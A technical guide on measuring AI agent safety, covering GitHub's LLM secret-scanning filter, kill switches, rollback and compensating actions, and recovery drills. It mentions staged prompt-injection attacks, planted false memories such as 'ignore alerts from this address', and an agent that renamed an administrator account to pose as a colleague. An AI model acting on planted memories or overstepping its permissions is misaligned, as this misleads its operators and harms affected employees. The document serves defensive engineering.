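GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, searches that code for secrets such as passwords and access keys. Software finds text that might be a secret and gives it to a language model with the surrounding code, and the model judges whether the secret is real. The model has little agency, since it does not choose a series of steps or change the customer's code. It can still cause harm by dismissing a real secret, because an attacker may find a key that its owner does not know is exposed.

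GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* reports that an early version did reasonably well on test cases that staff had selected by hand, so GitHub gave it to a small group of customers. It failed "spectacularly" in some of their projects because those projects contained unusual file types missing from the tests. GitHub added reports from those customers to its tests, tried stronger models and released a second version to more people.

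Before general release in October 2024, GitHub did something close to a replay by scanning some of those customers' code again with the latest version, without affecting their alerts. False alarms fell by as much as 94% in some organisations, and the new version missed very few real passwords. GitHub doesn't give the exact number it missed, although missed passwords matter more than false alarms.

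The company has since tested a newer system for filtering false alarms. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, published in June 2026, reports that the system removed 75.76% of false alarms that customers had confirmed, against a target of 65%. The post gives the sample size as "hundreds" in one place and 1,500 in another. The sample contained only false alarms, so it cannot show how many real secrets the filter would hide. GitHub says that detection remained strong and that it was still evaluating the system on live traffic.

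To handle that risk, GitHub made fewer false alarms the goal and treated recall as a safety limit, according to its advice on evaluating models before production. A version could advance only if any fall in recall stayed within a range set beforehand, however many false alarms it removed. On one offline dataset, the chosen version removed 95% of false alarms and met the limit. This dataset differs from the one behind the 75.76% figure, so the two results do not show an improvement over time.

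An invented example shows why the limit matters. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 100 real secrets and 900 false alarms. Removing 95% of the false alarms saves developers from checking 855 alerts, or about 142 hours of work at 10 minutes each. If recall also falls by two percentage points, two real secrets are missed. One might open an empty test account and the other a customer database, so comparing the hours saved with the number of secrets missed is not enough.

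GitHub sensibly concluded that the offline result justified live experiments and nothing more. GitHub's labels from live use are hard to interpret because developers close alerts for many reasons, but live code has the strange files and missing context that made the first version fail.

### Which results measured harm or protection

The comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions is the only published measure of harm in real use among the four cases. Microsoft's graded alerts measure part of the protection its agent provides, since a correct alert gives a security team the chance to stop an attack. The main results for Claude in Chrome and GitHub are indirect measures of security outcomes.

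| Product | Closest published measure | What it leaves out | A more direct measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Success rate of staged attacks | How often users encounter attacks and what they lose | Confirmed harmful actions per million browser tasks |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Serious harm in flagged sessions | Sessions that nobody flagged, and differences between users | Serious harm per 10,000 sessions, with the mode assigned at random |
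| Microsoft's detection agent | Share of graded alerts that were correct | Attacks without an alert, and what teams did after an alert | Share of known attacks that teams stopped sooner because of the agent |
| GitHub's secret scanning | Share of known false alarms removed | Real secrets that the filter hid | Real secrets found in a random sample of dismissed alerts |

GitHub's direct measure would be the easiest to collect because the company already has the dismissed alerts and only needs people to check them. Anthropic's would be harder because randomly assigning users to manual approval would put some of them in the mode the company believes is less safe, and a user whose data leaks through a browser may never find out.

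## Proving at every stage that the agent can be stopped and its effects undone

Suppose a faulty update makes the account-alert agent end innocent employees' sessions. The company then has to stop the agent, revert it to a version without the fault, and get the affected employees back to work. Any one of these steps can succeed while the others fail, so a team needs to test them separately.

An off switch that only halts the model can leave requests in a queue, jobs on a schedule and other agents acting on the model's instructions. A better switch also withdraws the agent's credentials, so late requests fail. The team should time a stop from the operator's command to the last change in the affected systems, because the agent's last request may arrive well after the model stops. The repair script needs separate credentials, because the switch could otherwise block it too.

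Reverting to the old version can fail in more ordinary ways. AWS warns that teams that write a rollback procedure but don't rehearse it discover its faults during their first real incident. The stored copy of the old version may be broken, someone may lack a required permission, or the old prompt may no longer match the tools. The old version will also read any memories that the faulty version saved, unless someone removes them.

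Restoring an agent to an earlier state often does not fix the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A language model made these judgements, mostly about question-answering tasks, so the proportions are only a rough guide for security work.

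The same paper describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Rewinding the agent would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

### How reversible each action is

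Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's actions into four classes:

- **No effect.** The action changes nothing outside the agent, as when it reads a file.
- **Reversible.** A second action puts everything back exactly as it was.
- **Compensable.** No exact inverse exists, but a compensating action leads to an acceptable result, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
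- **Irreversible.** Nothing can make up for the effect, or the cost of doing so is prohibitive.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five levels, from R0 to R4. Their extra level, R3, covers actions that are hard to recover from because repair needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. It includes changes to access and availability. Applied to the account-alert agent, the two schemes would probably give these results:

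| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | No effect | R0: no effect |
| Add a label to an alert | Reversible | R1: restorable |
| Book an outside investigator who charges a fixed cancellation fee | Compensable | R2: compensable |
| End an employee's session | Compensable | R3: hard to recover |
| Disable an account | Reversible | R3: hard to recover |
| Send alert records to an outsider | Irreversible | R4: irreversible |

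The schemes differ most on disabling an account. The first scheme classes this as reversible because the setting is easy to switch back. But the account's owner can't work until it is restored, and an administrator may have to restore it. The second scheme is safer for deciding what an agent may do alone, because it classifies actions partly by who has to undo them.

An action's reversibility class does not measure how much harm the action does, and Waghmare and Sufi agree that reversibility should not replace an assessment of severity. They suggest asking a person before every R3 action, so an agent would need approval each time it ended a session. A company might reasonably decide that a lost session is minor enough to let the agent act alone within limits.

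Zhai and colleagues argue that how hard an action is to undo depends on the agent's tools, however capable its model is. A model that plans better can avoid sending the wrong email, but once the email has gone, any repair depends on the available tools. A team can therefore make an agent safer by adding an undo function to a tool or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

Assigning the classes takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, with help from AI. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. A team should write down its answers to those questions beside each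 label and then test those answers.

### Why an undo can fail

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if it was recorded in full, the agent or whoever is responsible for the repair already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

A disclosure fails the third requirement. If the agent sends an outsider a list of employees' home addresses, deleting the message does not erase what the outsider has already read. The company cannot change home addresses as easily as it can change a leaked password. Changing the password limits the damage, although it does not reverse anything an intruder has already done.

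Whether an action discloses something can depend on what the agent did earlier, since a web request can carry private data that the agent has just read. Waghmare and Sufi applied a rule that accounts for this to recorded runs from two test suites. In 29 successful attacks, they could identify the action that served the attacker. Their rule would have paused all 29 of those actions for approval, compared with 18 under a rule that asked for approval only before changes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. All 11 additional pauses depended on treating web visits as possible leaks, and the study did not test how people would have responded to the requests.

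An undo can also erase other people's changes. Suppose the agent mistakenly replaces an employee's usual access groups with one restricted group at 9:00. At 9:20, a manager adds the employee to a new project. If the company restores the list of groups from before 9:00 at 9:40, it removes both the agent's mistake and the manager's change.

Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's changes to files. Restoring a saved copy erased the later edit in all eight cases where someone had made one. A method that merged the versions removed the agent's change and kept the later edit in the four cases where the two were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where they overlapped, it left the file for a person to resolve. In a database test, the agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also erased the row. The database then matched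 its starting state exactly, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have passed a repair that lost data.

A repair script should therefore check that the record still contains what the agent wrote. If someone has changed it since, the script should stop so that a person can decide what to do. The check and the repair have to happen as one operation, since the record could change between them. The study did not test simultaneous changes.

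### Checkpoints, held effects and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved state that the team can later restore. It works well for files and programs inside a sandbox that only the agent uses. It cannot restore a customer's inbox or another company's service.

When an agent's action would affect an outside system, a team can hold the action until someone approves it. For example, software can keep an email the agent has prepared in an outbox. If a reviewer rejects the task, there is nothing to undo because the email was never sent. This delays the action, which matters when the action would disconnect an intruder.

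Compensating actions are for effects that have already happened. Database researchers developed this approach in the 1980s for long sequences of changes, which they called sagas. Software records how to undo each step and, after a failure, runs those actions in reverse order. Suppose the account-alert agent restricts an employee's access in three steps:

1. It creates a restricted group in the staff directory.
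2. It moves the employee's account from its usual groups into the restricted one.
3. It emails the employee to explain the restriction.

If the alert proves false, the company works backwards:

1. It emails a correction.
2. It moves the account back to its saved groups, provided that nobody has changed them since.
3. It deletes the restricted group.

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the company deleted the group first, the deletion might fail because the group still had a member, or it might leave the employee in no group. Zhai and colleagues' published algorithm runs its compensating actions in the original order, so it could cause either problem.

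The software should also compensate only for steps that took effect. If the run stopped before the first email went out, a correction email would confuse the employee. Compensation can also fail partway, so each compensating step needs the same protection against lost replies and duplicates as the original action.

### What four recovery systems restore

*STRATUS* describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that STRATUS divides repairs into short sequences and keeps a stack of the actions taken. The system keeps or rejects each sequence based on a measure of how serious the fault is, and a separate agent undoes the actions in rejected sequences. On two test suites, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents.

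*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes file changes in a copy of the workspace and holds messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks where the information in each pending effect came from, so it can catch a secret that passes from a log to a summary to a chat message, even if every step looks harmless.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a policy violation. An agent without protection carried out all 45 violations. Cordon stopped all of them in time, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. Approving every task added 5.8 seconds to an average of 25.6 seconds, but a human analyst could take much longer than the approvals in this test. Cordon cannot recall a message after releasing it.

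*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores files, running programs and a remote database together. Before the agent changes a database row, Planarian saves the row's contents, and it also records which rows the change affected. To undo a series of changes, it puts the old rows back in reverse order. It refuses any request it has no method for reversing, which is a sensible default but limits what the agent can do. The prototype supports databases but not email or other remote services. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses, which would often be false for a staff directory.

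*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose an earlier checkpoint to return to when it gets stuck. The system restores the agent's workspace files and its memory of the task, then adds a summary of what went wrong. It cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services.

| System | What it restores | What its tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Changes to cloud services, through a stack of actions to undo | Faults repaired: at least 1.5 times as many as earlier agents |
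| Cordon | Files; it also cancels effects that are still in the outbox | 45 of 45 violations stopped; 15 of 15 recoveries passed |
| Planarian | Files, running programs and a database | 1% to 3% more time per task in system and database work |
| AgentRewind | Files and the agent's memory of the task | More of 82 engineering tasks completed than with three other strategies |

These tests measured different things. STRATUS and AgentRewind measured how much work agents finished, which can improve because undoing a mistake gives the agent another try. That is weak evidence that each undo was complete. Planarian's tests measured speed and, in games, scores. Cordon's tests are the most useful model for a security team because they counted the differences that remained after an undo and checked whether work could continue.

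Those recovery tests used five scripted failures, each run three times. Cordon took a median of 4 milliseconds to undo the changes and left no differences. A basic restore with Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, left a median of 73 differences and failed all 15 checks. A more thorough Git clean-up left a median of zero differences but still failed three checks, because it did not restore a file's permissions. For a security team, one file the wrong people can open may matter more than 73 stray temporary files, so the worst case belongs in the report alongside the median.

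There is still little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and describes rollback as the rarest capability for managing that information.

### When a restored agent repeats itself

Restoring an agent can cause new harm. Suppose the company saves the account-alert agent's state at 9:00, and the agent ends a session at 9:05. The agent then crashes, and the company restores the 9:00 copy. The restored agent has no record of ending the session, so it may end the employee's new session after they log back in. In a payment system, the same mistake would mean paying someone twice.

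Withdrawn permissions can return in the same way. If an administrator withdraws the agent's permission to disable accounts at 9:03, and the agent stores its permissions in its own memory, restoring the 9:00 copy brings that permission back. Ding and colleagues therefore treat rollback as something an attacker could exploit. The restored agent should get its permissions from the live permission service, not from a saved list.

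In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five software frameworks for building agents continue after an interruption and found that no two behaved alike. CrewAI repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph repeated completed work after the operating system killed the program, but not after a planned pause. A team that tested only planned pauses would have missed this fault.

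Khan also found that one human approval could authorise several actions. When several copies of a program resumed the same approved step at once, the action usually ran once for each copy. A shared record of used approvals fixed this by letting one copy proceed and blocking the others before they acted.

A log of outside effects addresses both kinds of repetition. The team has to keep it separate from the state they restore, or the rollback will erase it too. Before each action, software records the exact request, the approval for it and a unique key. Afterwards, it records the result. When the agent restarts, the software skips every action logged as complete.

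An action with no recorded result is hard to handle. The software has to check the affected system or resend the original request with its original key. Letting the model rewrite the request is risky because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the wording may change, and a key calculated from the new wording may not match the old one. Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it leaves the case for later review or compensation.

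A log without that check helps very little. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a recovery method that kept a local record of requests but could not check with outside services what had happened. It recovered from 43.9% of faults, compared with 42.8% for simply retrying.

### Measuring a recovery

Three measures cover most of what a team needs to know:

| Measure | Definition | Example: a drill that ends 10 volunteers' sessions |
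|---|---|---|
| Restoration rate | Harmful effects fully repaired without losing anyone's later work ÷ all harmful effects | Nine volunteers get everything back: 90% |
| Time to restore | Time when a check confirms the repair − time of the harmful effect | The sessions end at 9:00 and the last repair is confirmed at 9:41: 41 minutes |
| Remaining damage | Everything that is still wrong or lost afterwards | One volunteer loses a draft |

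Before the drill, the team should define "fully repaired" for each action. For a compensable action, it means reaching a result the team has agreed to accept. The team should also divide the time to restore into the time spent noticing the problem, stopping the agent and repairing the effects. If those 41 minutes consist of 28 to notice, 2 to stop and 11 to repair, a better alarm will save more time than a faster repair script.

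The restoration rate helps to estimate *r* in the earlier formula for lasting harm, which is the share of harmful results that someone repairs. But everyone in a drill knows that something has gone wrong. In real use, people have to notice first:

r = share of harmful effects that someone notices × share of those that the team restores

If people notice 60% of wrongful endings and the team restores 95% of those, r is 57%. An agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, and no response removed the error.

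### A drill for each stage

| Stage | Drill | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Component test | Run each action, then its inverse, and compare the states | A difference that the team had not agreed to accept |
| Workflow test | Make the run fail after every step, then recover | A duplicate, missing or half-finished change |
| Adversarial test | Plant a false memory, let the agent use it, then find and remove it | The false memory still affects a task, or a good memory disappears |
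| Replay | Upgrade the agent, revert it and rerun the same records | The reverted version behaves differently from the original |
| Shadow run | Use the off switch, and check repair plans against live systems | A query arrives after the stop, or a plan would not work |
| Controlled release | Reverse a real, low-stakes action and time it | The repair takes too long or leaves unexpected damage |

Component tests should include unusual starting states. Waghmare and Sufi found that Git's documented way to undo a saved change worked in ordinary cases, but when they used it halfway through merging two versions, the files came back and Git lost its record of the merge. The team should also repeat each test with another user making a change between the action and its undo.

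**Workflow tests** need to inject faults at several points within each step. Sah and colleagues list five: before the change, during it, after the change but before the reply, after the reply but before the agent saves its progress, and during compensation. In the restricted-access example, the first four apply to each of the three steps and the last applies to each of the three repairs, so a full drill has 15 runs.

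Each of those runs needs a matching run without a fault, because otherwise the team can't tell whether the agent failed to recover or could never do the task. Sah and colleagues paired runs in this way for 12 workflows. In the runs with a fault, the change went through but the reply never arrived. Agents completed 2,406 of the 2,880 tasks when there was no fault, but only 1,124 of those 2,406 (46.7%) when there was one.

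These runs used two small open models, but later tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 also showed a gap. An agent's recovery score depends partly on the services it uses. On the three services that recognised idempotency keys, agents that used them recovered every time without creating duplicates. On five workflows with no such protection, retrying produced a duplicate in every run.

Adversarial tests have to trace what the agent did with a false memory. If the agent saved the rule "ignore alerts from this address" and later wrote a summary based on it, deleting the rule does not remove the summary. The team should put a unique marker in the planted memory, record which later memories and actions relied on that memory, and remove or repair all of them. Restoring an old checkpoint is not enough if that checkpoint already contains the planted memory.

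Two studies show why the team should repeat ordinary tasks afterwards. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) traces which memories and actions depend on a faulty memory. Its method had a recovery rate of 85.3% and kept all the good memories, but the error recurred in 26.6% of cases. The method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) weakens suspicious memories and later strengthens those that prove harmless. Without the strengthening, a medical-records agent's accuracy was 67% instead of 85%. The team would miss that loss if it only checked whether the attack had stopped.

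Replay is a good time to rehearse rolling back to an earlier version, because the agent's actions have no effects outside the test. The team should keep the memories the newer version wrote, since a real rollback would leave them in place. A model's answers vary between runs, so the team should compare how often each version proposes an action and not expect identical text.

**Shadow runs** let the team test the off switch under real load, while the agent is running searches and has more alerts waiting. After the stop, no further queries should appear under the agent's credentials, and the waiting alerts should reach analysts.

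The team can also write a repair plan for every action the agent proposes. For a disabled account, the plan might list the saved settings, the person who can restore them and the conditions that must still hold. Software then checks the plan against the live directory immediately, after an hour and after a day. If 98% of plans would work immediately but only 80% after a day, the company knows how much a day's delay in noticing a mistake lowers its chance of repairing it.

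A team could go further and block any action without a workable repair plan. Kang and colleagues tested such a rule with six models in three kinds of customer service. It improved average task scores in eight of the 18 combinations, with the largest gains for weaker models handling airline bookings. Stronger models often did worse because the rule blocked actions they needed. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they show the rule's drawbacks better than its benefits. The plans also came from handwritten tool descriptions, which can be wrong, so teams still need drills.

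**Controlled release** tests the repair on a real system. The agent ends a consenting volunteer's session without warning the help desk. The team times how long someone takes to notice, stop the agent and get the volunteer back to work, then checks for lost drafts, interrupted uploads and unsent messages.

The result may depend on the volunteer's software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from an editor with formatting. Closing a tab is not the same as ending a session, but a successful drill with one application is still weak evidence about the others.

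The drill also helps the company estimate how much harm a fault could do before anyone stops it. The release limits the agent to 5 endings an hour. If a faulty agent uses the whole allowance at a steady rate, and people take 30 minutes to notice and stop it, the expected number of wrong actions is:

5 per hour × 0.5 hours = 2.5

If the agent uses its whole allowance at once, it could end 5 sessions in those 30 minutes. This maximum assumes the limit covers any 60-minute period. If the counter resets on the hour, the agent could end 5 sessions at 9:55 and another 5 at 10:00, so the maximum doubles to 10. The team can test this by sending requests just before and just after the hour.

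Before the release, the company should decide how much unrepaired damage it can accept and set the limits to match. If the drill takes two hours instead of 30 minutes, the expected number of wrong actions rises to 10. The company can then lower the hourly limit or improve its alarms before trying again. A few successful drills cannot rule out frequent failures, so the team should keep running them after the release begins, with different people on duty and at different times of day.
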